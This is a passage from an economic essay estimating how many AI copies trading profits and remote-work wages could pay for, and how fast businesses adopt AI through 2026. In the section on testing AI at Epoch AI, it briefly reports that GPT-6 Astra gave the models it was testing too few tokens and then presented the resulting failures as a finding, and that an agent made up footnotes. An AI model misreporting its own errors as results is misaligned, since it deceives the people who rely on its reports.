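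Wang tested small and mid-sized models, and Li and colleagues' systems used GPT-4o, so larger and newer models might do better, but there is little evidence of this so far. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tested ten frontier models on trading shares in large Chinese companies from 2024 to 2026 and found that their returns came mostly from the overall market and from investment styles. In *LiveOption* (2026), agents that traded options typically lost money on every kind of task.

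Barton and colleagues also gave three leading models the same 416 recorded trading situations and found no detectable difference in the quality of their decisions. The full set cost $204 to run with Claude Fable 5 and $8 with Qwen3.7-Plus. At those rates, an agent that made one decision every 15 minutes, day and night, would cost about $17,000 a year with Claude Fable 5 and $700 with Qwen3.7-Plus. To cover its token costs on a $10,000 account, the agent would have to earn 170% a year with Claude Fable 5 or 7% with Qwen3.7-Plus.

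All of this evidence concerns general models that trade from prices and news with little or no special training. A firm that trained models on its own data might do better, and would have good reason to keep that secret. High-Flyer's long record shows that some AI systems built by experts specifically for trading can beat the market.

### How many copies trading could pay for

The table shows how many copies could run all year on the trading profits above. An agent costs $10 an hour, as in the Bun project, and a light copy costs 4 cents an hour, as in the first example of 50 copies per chip.

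| Yearly income | Amount | Agents | Light copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer's estimated revenue in 2025 | $0.7 billion | 8,000 | 2 million |
| All latency races in the world's stock markets | $5 billion | 57,000 | 14 million |
| A $10 billion fund with Medallion's average return | $6.6 billion | 75,000 | 19 million |

These figures are high because they leave no money for staff, data or the owners of the capital. A developer with idle chips could run more agents, because it would pay only the cost of serving them. If that cost were 15% of the price, as at Anthropic, Medallion's profit would support about 500,000 agents, still a small fraction of the 30 million or more in Li's count. The millions of light copies are affordable, but they would have little to do, because one good forecast is enough to place the best order.

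Trading would have to earn even more to pay for Karnofsky's 317 million copies. Each would cost $4,400 a year, so Medallion's profit would pay for 1.5 million of them. By the cube rule, a forecasting advantage six times as large would multiply the profit by 216, enough to pay for them all. But the best orders would then be 36 times as large, or 36% of the day's volume in the earlier example. Other investors would also have to lose about $1.4 trillion a year to the copies, and most would stop trading with them long before they lost that much.

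Bigger markets would raise trading income more reliably. In the formula, the maximum profit is proportional to trading volume if volatility stays the same, so a new market as large and as predictable as an existing one would double the income. One proposed market is futures on the price of AI tokens. Such a market is profitable only if other people trade in it, and rival AI systems would enter it too.

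A developer could also rent trading agents to other people and earn fees whether or not the agents make money. The agents in the Qwen experiment traded about $20 million in total, so the organisers' 2% share of the fees was about $400,000. The agents used 70 billion tokens, which would cost about $63,000 at 90 cents per million. This business also depends on customers, and only 16% of the accounts in that experiment made a profit.

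## Copies used in place of remote workers

Wages could pay for millions of agents, compared with tens of thousands from trading profits. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of all work needs only a computer and an internet connection. If so, at $50 an hour, American employers pay more than $5 trillion a year for such work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that ordinary work of this kind will bring in most of the money from AI. They disagree with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who have all emphasised scientific progress.

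### Research and ordinary jobs

Between 1988 and 2022, US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 percentage points of this to research and development (R&D) that private firms paid for. Erdil and Barnett add about the same amount for public research, for a total of 0.4 points, or 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from more equipment and buildings per worker, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods.

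One estimate is that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more R&D. By that estimate, doubling the labour supply would raise output by 52%, and doubling R&D would raise it by 9%.

By the same figures, however, an extra dollar spent on researchers would add about four times as much to output as a dollar spent on other workers, because research has a fifth of the effect of labour in general for a twentieth of the wages. Some of the effect credited to researchers is due to laboratories and equipment. Even so, the first copies may be worth most in research, while the far larger number that could follow would have to do ordinary work.

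Erdil and Barnett expect companies to use few copies for research, because most of the benefit of a discovery goes to people other than its owner. An AI developer keeps more of the benefit than most companies, because a better model raises the value of every copy it sells. If research had raised Anthropic's sales by 10% in the third quarter of 2026, that would have added $1.7 billion in revenue. This helps explain why Anthropic spent at least 2.5 times as much on compute for training, research and internal use as on serving paying customers. But research is worth this much only to a developer with large sales, so revenue from ordinary work must ultimately pay for it.

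Erdil and Barnett accept that official data may understate the value of research. But they calculate that even if R&D caused all the productivity growth that equipment doesn't explain, 1% more R&D would raise output by 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour. They also doubt that AI could keep speeding up its own development on a fixed number of chips. If researchers and experiments can replace each other only as easily as labour and capital do in US manufacturing, the process would stall before software became ten times more efficient.

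Their other argument is that AI able to do a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs. They list 14 tasks of a medical scientist and judge that only six can be done with abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Medicine is a favourable example for this argument, whereas AI research happens almost entirely on computers. Claude already led 26% of AI research at Anthropic in August 2026, before AI had replaced most office workers.

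### What automating remote work would add

Epoch AI has estimated how much the US economy would grow if AI did all the work that people can do from home with a computer. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and checked a small random sample by hand. The model labelled 34% of the tasks as remote. Few jobs consist mainly of such tasks, and in only 13% of occupations are the five most important tasks all remote.

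The estimate treats output as a combination of remote work R and other work N, both set to 1 at the start:

output = (0.34 × R^ρ + 0.66 × N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily remote and non-remote work can replace each other. When remote work becomes abundant, its share of the economy shrinks if σ is below 1, as farming's did when machines took over most of its labour. If σ is above 1, the share grows, as that of textiles did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution.

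Epoch AI's pessimistic value for σ is 0.5, and the formula then becomes

output = 1 / (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

With unlimited remote work, the first term disappears and output rises to 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its original level. Epoch AI also assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move to other jobs, which raises N by 26% and output to 1.26/0.66, or 1.9 times the original. Epoch AI describes this as a doubling of the economy.

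The table applies the formula to other elasticities, with half of the displaced workers changing jobs in every case.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times as much remote work | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 12 | No ceiling |
| 4 | 3.8 | 26 | 240 | No ceiling |
| 10 | 4.0 | 31 | 300 | No ceiling |

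In Epoch AI's optimistic case, which assumes an elasticity of 10, the economy would grow more than tenfold. Spread over a decade, that would be growth of more than 25% a year, compared with about 7% if output doubled. The author thinks the optimistic case is the more likely of the two.

Epoch AI's main evidence for a high elasticity comes from the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, partly because millions of people stopped working altogether. Fitting the formula to US data since 2008 gives an elasticity of 12.9, though the author advises readers not to rely on this figure. However, the pandemic showed that many people could do their usual jobs from home, not that more remote work such as accounting can make up for less in-person work such as nursing or building.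 The author acknowledges a similar objection but replies that the gain would still be large, because more of the economy's work would then count as remote.

Epoch AI also uses the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour as a guide. A review of 682 estimates found that most were between 1 and 3, and suggested a true value near 4 after correcting for bias in what researchers publish. The pessimistic 0.5 comes from studies of food and other goods, which are poor substitutes for each other. The right value for remote work probably also depends on how long companies have to adapt. A company may need its receptionists this year but could redesign its offices to need fewer in ten years.

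The ceiling also depends on the share of work that is remote. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that the 37% of US jobs that people could do from home accounted for about 46% of wages. Using 46% instead of 34% raises the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 from 1.9 to 2.6 times today's output.

The formula leaves out buildings and machines. If their quantity stayed fixed and they accounted for 40% of income, as in the earlier example based on Hanson's argument, the 31-fold gain in the table would shrink to about 8-fold and the 1.9-fold gain to about 1.5-fold. The largest gains in the table therefore also require a huge increase in buildings and machines.

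### How many copies employers would pay for

A high output figure doesn't mean that every copy behind it would earn its cost. In the formula, the pay for an hour of remote work changes by a factor of

(output / R)^(1/σ)

If the elasticity is 0.5 and there is 100 times as much remote work, pay falls from $50 an hour to less than 2 cents. At that rate, even a light copy that costs 4 cents an hour to run would lose money, so its owner would stop adding copies long before then.

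Suppose an agent costs $10 an hour, as in the Bun project, and does as much in an hour as a person. The United States has about 160 million workers, and 34% of their work equals the full-time work of about 54 million people.

| Elasticity (σ) | Remote work at which pay falls to $10 an hour | Agents running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 times today's | 47 million |
| 1 | 14 times today's | 190 million |
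| 10 | Never, because pay stays above $44 | As many as the chips can run |

Even with the pessimistic elasticity, American employers alone could pay for more agents than Li's low estimate of how many the chips shipped through 2027 could run. Those 47 million agents would bring in about $4.1 trillion a year, within the $2.6 to $5.3 trillion that Li and Bye calculated for a fifth of those chips. All of this assumes the agents can do every remote task as well as a person.

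That much revenue would justify far more investment than developers make today. Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At that ratio, $4.1 trillion of revenue a year would support $2.4 trillion a year of spending on compute, about 60 times Anthropic's rate in that quarter. But if competition pushed prices down towards running costs, much less would be left to pay for new data centres.

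The supply of chips would limit Epoch AI's larger scenarios for some time. Expanding remote work by 100 to 1,000 times would take tens of billions of digital workers. Epoch AI calculates that ten billion of them, each using 10^14 FLOP per second, would need about 250 million H100 chips running at maximum efficiency. At the 10^15 FLOP per second per chip used in earlier examples, they would need a billion chips. Li's agents would supply only 3 to 13 times the hours of today's American remote work, even if all the agents worked for American employers.

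### Bottleneck tasks and smaller forecasts

A low elasticity matters so much because of bottleneck tasks, which AI cannot yet do and which limit output however much other work it automates. If agents took over all of a hospital's billing, records and appointments, the hospital could still treat only as many patients as its nurses and surgeons had time for, even if the agents became cheaper or more numerous.

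*AI's most important number has never been measured* applies the same reasoning to office work, using Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a computer program can gain from speeding up one of its parts. If a fifth of the work has to stay human, output can rise at most fivefold, and if a tenth does, at most tenfold. According to the essay, published estimates of this fraction are based on how people spend their time now, which may be very different from the minimum human time the work requires. For example, a manager who spends half the week in meetings might need only an hour of them.

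The economist Daron Acemoglu made a far smaller forecast than Epoch AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took about 20% of US work to be exposed to AI, expected companies to find it profitable to automate about 23% of that within ten years, and put the average saving at about 14% of the cost of those tasks:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66%

This is the total productivity gain over the whole ten years. Acemoglu's figures imply that AI will take over about 4.6% of all work, compared with 34% in Epoch AI's estimate. He also expects a modest saving on each task, while Epoch AI assumes that digital workers become almost unlimited. If copies did 4.6% of the work at almost no cost, the formula with an elasticity of 0.5 would give a gain of about 5%, even if none of the displaced workers found other jobs.

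Some of Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. His 23% came from a study of what image recognition would cost companies, and the price of a given level of AI performance has since fallen by roughly half every quarter. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects more broadly that most economists who study AI ignore the possibility that it will speed up its own development. It also criticises most work on explosive growth for ignoring the practical limits on running an AI company.

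The economists Jones and Tonetti include automated research in their model and still predict slow change. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The economy gains as machines take over more tasks, but people's slow improvement at the remaining tasks limits the gain. They forecast that output will be only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

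Jones and Tonetti's result depends on their assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below 1. A low value is plausible for tasks within one production process, and Demirer and colleagues estimated only 0.25 for software. Across the whole economy, customers can also switch to products that need less human work, which would raise the elasticity. The range from a few per cent to more than tenfold is so wide because nobody has yet measured the elasticity for AI that can do most office tasks.

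### How well AI does an employee's work

These forecasts depend on how much of an employee's work AI can do. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho, a researcher there, tested this on three tasks from his workplace. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get AI to do it alone, and counted it as a success only if he would have used the result. None of the attempts succeeded.

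| Task | Result | Ho's date for an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website of an economic model | It worked, but gave wrong predictions and lacked some features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from survey data | Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | One agent copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

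The website runs GATE, Epoch AI's model, with more than 40 parameters, of how automation could affect growth. Claude Code's version predicted that the world economy would grow by 3% to 6% a year, far below the real model's main scenario. Ho said most economists would probably find the faulty version more believable.

The article still had many small errors after two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments. The last task usually takes Ho about two hours of tedious clicking, but it gave the agents more trouble than the other two. The tasks he chose are not the hardest parts of his job. He doesn't expect to lose his job once AI can do all three, because he would move on to work that AI still did badly. He expects to spend more of his time managing several AIs and working out ideas.

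In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) later tested AI on more of Epoch AI's work, using five categories of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. They scored each result against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be content to let AI do the task. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

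A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI saves 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues would have rejected each of these results or sent it back for changes, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about those models. Someone has to check the whole experiment to catch such a mistake, and that can take much of the time the agent saved.

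Hong (2026) reported on 17 November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that six models, including these two newer ones, all fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra the same day (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). In one of OpenAI's published results, the model answered 62.5% of the questions on an analyst test correctly on all five attempts. An employer needs a model to be consistently correct before it can stop checking the work.

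Epoch AI's tests probably make AI look somewhat less useful than it is. Before the October test, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step in its own work. A test that drops the tasks AI has mastered will keep showing failures even as AI automates more work. Epoch AI's staff also do unusually demanding research, and many office jobs have more routine tasks.

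Tests on other people's work show faster progress. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. The newer agents also had better supporting software, so better models account for only part of the gain.

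AI does much better on short written tasks. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) asked workers to judge AI's answers to more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. Their more than 17,000 evaluations showed high and quickly improving performance across a wide range of tasks. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that even high scores on tests of office work would not show that AI can do a whole job, because the tasks are clearly defined and fairly self-contained. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* similarly describes the model as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that such tasks are only one part of most jobs.

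Price also limits the work that AI can take over. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. They expect the best models to have most of their effect in a few fields, such as chip design, finance and law. Cheaper models could do some of the rest. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra outscored Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the estimated cost per task.

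The freelance result suggests roughly how many copies remote work could pay for now. If AI could do 15.8% of remote tasks, it could do 5.4% of all work. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited copies would then raise output by 6% to 9%, depending on whether half of the displaced workers found other jobs. At $10 an hour, American employers would pay for about 5 million agents, a tenth of the 47 million that would be worth their cost if AI did every remote task. Freelance projects are not a representative sample of office work, so the true number could be well above or below 5 million. Still, that is about five times as many agents as Anthropic's annualised revenue would have paid for in October, so use could grow a lot as more businesses adopt them.

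## How fast businesses and workers take up AI

American employers could already pay for about 5 million agents to do the remote work that AI can do now, but most of them don't use AI. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses and asks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said yes.

The Bureau has changed its question twice, which makes the trend harder to follow. Tabarrok (2026) explains in *AI and Employment* that the Bureau first asked whether firms used AI to produce goods and services. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes, and by late 2025 about 10% did. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. Little of that jump was new use, since a builder who used AI only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question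 and yes to the new one. For the broader question, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by Kent Applied lists 21.8% for late July and 24.6% for early October.

The second change came on 19 October, when the survey began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces this to a presidential order that made federal agencies drop the term "artificial intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share saying yes fell to 24.2%. Nobody has established that the new name caused these shifts. In the next survey, 25.0% said yes.

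Large firms use AI more than small ones. In Willison's chart, which averages six surveys, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it by early October, up from about 30% in February. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees the figure was 21% to 24%.

### What a curve through the figures implies

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. On this curve the odds of use, meaning the share p of users divided by the share of non-users, grow at a constant rate k:

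p / (1 − p) = A × e^(k × t)

Here A is the odds at the start and t is the time in years. Between November 2025 and July 2026 the share rose from about 18% to about 22%, so the odds rose from 0.220 to 0.282. That makes k about 0.376 a year. A share of 80% means odds of 4, and the time from July 2026 to reach it is

ln(4 / 0.282) / 0.376 ≈ 7 years

This answer changes a lot with the choice of readings.

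| Readings used | Growth in the odds per year | Years from the later reading to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3% (16 November 2025) and 17.5% (8 February 2026) | 6% | 49 |
| 18% and 22%, rounded, eight months apart | 46% | 7.1 |
| 17.3% (16 November) and 21.8% (26 July) | 52% | 6.4 |
| 17.3% (16 November) and 24.6% (4 October) | 66% | 5.0 |
| 21.8% (26 July) and 24.6% (4 October) | 127% | 3.1 |

A logistic curve can be fitted exactly to any two points, so the fit is no evidence that adoption follows one. If the readings of 18% and 22% were each off by half a point in opposite directions, the estimated time to reach 80% could be as short as 5.6 years or as long as 9.5. The formula also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. If a quarter of firms never find a use for it, the share will never reach 80%.

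The evidence supports five years somewhat better than seven. On the old question, the share rose from 3.7% to about 10% in roughly two years, so the odds grew by about 65% a year, almost the same rate as on the broader question up to October. But this is a short record of a young technology.

Short runs of data have already misled people. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used Census figures released in November 2025 to estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, and described a sharp decline at the largest businesses. On the new question, use at those businesses then rose by about ten percentage points in eight months.

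Firms' own plans have been a better guide to their use of AI, at least over six months. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and actual use matched this by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20% to 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months. Use in October and early November was slightly above that range.

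The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects slower growth. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) reports the OECD's estimate that 20.3% of firms in member countries used AI in 2025. Without more government support, that share would reach about 45% by the end of the decade, and more than 80% among large firms. The rise to 45% implies that the odds of a firm using AI grow by about 26% a year, less than half the recent American rate. Cloud computing, like AI, is cheap to start using and has been on sale for about two decades, but only 54.6% of firms used it in 2025.

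### Why surveys disagree

Other surveys give much higher figures than the Census Bureau's, mostly because they count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, shows how much the adoption rate depends on whether a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank with 100,000. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Bureau's figure with a survey of workers.

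| Who counts | Date | Share using or paying for AI |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, all counted equally | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers using generative AI for their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
| Firms in a survey of executives in four countries | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| Business customers of the payments company Ramp | October 2026 | 56.8% |

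The fourth figure is from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives. The last is from Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which uses records of its customers' purchases. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that these records miss free tools and AI features inside other software. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American firms.

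Workers often start using AI before their employers make any decision about it. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that 19% of small-business workers said employees exploring on their own had mostly driven its use, while 11% credited guidance from the organisation. A manager who fills in the Census form may not know about this use. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports that by 2026 about 55% of American workers said they used AI on the job.

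### How much each user uses

The share of American firms using AI can at most quadruple, but the amount each firm uses could grow far more. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives regularly used AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week.

Spending is even more uneven. In October 2026 the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI. Firms in the top 10% of spenders spent $801, and those in the top 1% spent a median of $10,200. At $10 an hour, the price of the agents that rewrote Bun, the median firm could buy each employee about an hour and a half of agent work a month. The median firm in the top 1% could keep 1.4 agents running day and night for each employee, slightly more than OpenAI's researchers used in August.

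If employers of all 160 million American workers spent as much per employee as Ramp's median firm, they would spend $31 billion a year, enough to run about 360,000 agents. If they spent at the level of the top 10% of firms, they would spend $1.5 trillion a year, enough for nearly 18 million. The number of copies therefore depends much more on whether ordinary firms come to spend as much as today's heavy users than on how many firms try AI.

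There was little sign of that in the autumn of 2026. Ramp reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Most of these businesses are technology, finance and technical-services firms backed by venture capital. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share grew from only 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, which shows that AI can spread quickly to a second department. One reader suggested that many of the biggest spenders may build AI into products they sell to other businesses. If so, ordinary firms use more AI than their own bills show.

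Token counts show much faster growth. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, agents' token use rose 14-fold between February and August 2026, while people's rose 2.8-fold, according to Tom's Hardware. Use by customers that OpenRouter could not clearly place in either group rose 4.7-fold. OpenRouter identifies agents by signs such as how often they call tools and how quickly their requests follow one another.

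Most of the increase came from agents rereading stored (cached) text. More than 85% of agents' tokens in August were cached, so agents processed at most 1.1 trillion tokens of new text a day. In February they used about half a trillion tokens a day in total. If none of those were cached, the amount of new text only doubled. If the cached share was the same as in August, it grew 14-fold. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter, attributes nearly all of agents' relative growth to cached tokens, which points to the lower end of this range.

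Token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold during 2026 while spending grew only 7.6-fold, according to UDN's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026), so the average price per token fell by a factor of nearly six. The article puts the elasticity of demand at 1.6 in the third quarter and 1.2 so far in the fourth, down from 5.5 earlier. At an elasticity of 1.2, halving the price would multiply use by 2.3 but raise spending by only 15%.

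Ramp's data give a similar result, an elasticity of about 1.1. Firms' AI spending rose 1.65% in October while the average price per token fell 21%, so they bought roughly 29% more tokens. Neither estimate isolates the effect of price, because better models and new customers also increase use. The elasticity for price alone may well be below 1, in which case cheaper tokens would reduce what customers spend on copies.

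### Help with tasks or whole jobs

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling AI agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies may need time before agents pay off, but some are probably paying for agents that save them little.

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults. One in five said AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The margin of error from sampling alone is about 2.4 percentage points either way. The result shows that AI replaces some paid work, but not how much, because a worker who delegated one task counts the same as one who delegated a hundred.

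OpenAI compared what AI could do in each occupation with how workers use it. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* reports that 18% of jobs are in the group at highest risk of automation, which includes bookkeeping and data entry. AI could in theory handle 90% of the tasks in these occupations, but workers use it for less than a quarter of those tasks. They still use it for three times as many of their relevant tasks as workers in less exposed jobs do. The gap between theoretical and actual use partly reflects slow adoption, but the 90% figure may also be too high, since tests of AI on real jobs find many failures on work that looks easy to automate.

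Most use still seems to follow people's working hours. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026), an economist at Ramp, looked at which days Ramp's customers used AI. Agents working around the clock would use a seventh of their tokens (14.3%) on Sundays. The actual share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for ordinary card purchases. Kharazian concludes that employees start and supervise most AI work.

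One reader objected that a support agent with no supervisor would also be idle on Sundays, because customers send most of their questions on weekdays. This is a good objection for customer support, but weekday demand explains little of the pattern while engineering accounts for most of the spending, because a coding agent with a long list of tasks could work all weekend. Idle time also affects how many employees a copy equals, since a copy that works only when its supervisor does supplies the hours of about one employee, not 4.2.

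Effects on employment and productivity are small so far. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of US firms said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. Two years earlier, 5.4% had reported a change even though only about 5% used AI, so some of these answers are unreliable.

Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026) describes an October update to the survey, which covered almost 9,000 executives in seven countries. The share of firms using AI had risen to 78%, but the executives thought it had added only 0.2% to annual productivity growth.

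### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would expect results like these, because they argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI models, the work of turning models into useful products, and the time people and organisations take to adapt. A developer can release a better model every few months without speeding up that adaptation.

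Their best-known example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts connected to the machines by belts. At first, owners replaced only the engine with an electric motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. According to 24 Chasa, the economist Paul David found that electricity began to raise productivity in American factories only in the 1920s, about four decades after it first appeared.

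Companies that use coding agents have run into a similar problem. The studies of AI and software found that these companies wrote code faster but then lacked people to review it and customers to use it. To gain more, they have to change how they review and release software. In a July statement quoted by CBS News, Kristina McElheran, who studies AI and productivity at the University of Toronto, said that AI requires "systemic change" and that this causes friction, particularly at established firms. The same article cites MIT research that found AI lowered productivity in manufacturing at first and raised it later.

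Companies also have to decide who pays when AI makes a mistake, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous or costly. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase has banned outside agents from logging in to accounts with customers' passwords, and that from 24 November Wells Fargo makes customers responsible for what their authorised agents do. Agents' purchases through one Stripe wallet grew nearly 80-fold between early September and mid-November, but from a low base that Stripe hasn't disclosed. On Uber, agents placed only about 500 of some 320 million orders in the last week of October.

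The physical changes needed to adopt AI should take less time than those needed to electrify factories. A factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electricity often had to buy new machines and rearrange or replace the building. Most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs, and a better model reaches every customer at once. AI also gets cheaper much faster than electricity did. Changes to rules, training and responsibility may still take as long as they did with electricity. In the small-business survey, only about one worker in ten had been offered formal AI training.

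### Drop-in workers and automated firms

On the opposing view, firms have to reorganise only because today's AI is a tool. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a "drop-in remote worker" by about 2027. A company would onboard it like a new employee, give it an account on the office messaging system, and leave it to complete projects that take weeks. It could work with the software, documents and managers the company already has.

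Aschenbrenner thought companies would take so long to build earlier models into their work that the drop-in worker might arrive first. The economic effect of AI would then jump rather than rise smoothly. Slow adoption in 2026 is therefore consistent with both his forecast and Narayanan and Kapoor's.

In a 2025 essay on fully automated firms, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that the main advantage of AI workers will come from copying. A firm could copy its best AI engineer or manager along with everything that AI has learned, combine what different copies know, and reproduce a whole successful team. Human firms can't do this, because a new office has to hire new people and rebuild its habits. If Patel is right, AI could spread even if some established companies don't adopt it, because firms built around AI could take their customers.

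The drop-in argument is weaker for large numbers of AI workers. A company can fit one more employee into an existing team, but if it hired ten for every person it has, it would need new ways to assign work, check results and divide responsibility. Firms would therefore have to reorganise before they could use tens of millions of AI workers, even if each one were a perfect substitute for an employee. Automated firms avoid this problem because they can start with the right organisation. But they would still have to win customers' trust, obtain licences and raise capital, and they would compete for the same limited supply of chips.

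### Which forecast fits the evidence

The evidence up to late 2026 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's description better. Use of AI has grown steadily, but most firms use little of it, and people still supervise most of the work. The falling share of use on Sundays is the hardest figure to reconcile with the idea that AI already works like an independent employee.

But this is weak evidence of how firms would respond to a drop-in worker, because none exists yet. All six models that Epoch AI tested in November fell short of its standard for employees. Slow uptake so far may mean that firms adapt slowly, or that AI isn't yet good enough to be worth more of their money. If firms are slow to adapt, a much better model would raise use only gradually, but if AI's ability is the limit, use could rise within months of a model passing tests like Epoch AI's.

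Some evidence already supports the second explanation. Software companies quickly adopted agents once they could complete whole coding tasks, and customer support's share of Ramp's classified spending rose about 17-fold in four months. Both kinds of work consist of separate tasks that a company can hand over without changing much else, so they are the easiest cases for adoption. Near-daily use of AI has also more than doubled, as Stewart notes, so existing users are finding more for it to do.

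AT&T's use of agents illustrates how the two limits interact. The company runs nearly 500 agent workflows, according to a comment on Kharazian's article. All of them started under human supervision, and each runs independently only after its accuracy passes the mid-to-high 90s. Under such a rule, a better model qualifies sooner, but someone still has to test it on every workflow.

There is little evidence yet that AI-run firms are displacing slow adopters. Many of the heaviest users in Ramp's data are new technology companies, which fits Patel's argument. But employment figures show no general shift, and some of these companies sell AI tools to the established firms they are supposed to replace.

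### When developers hold back their best models

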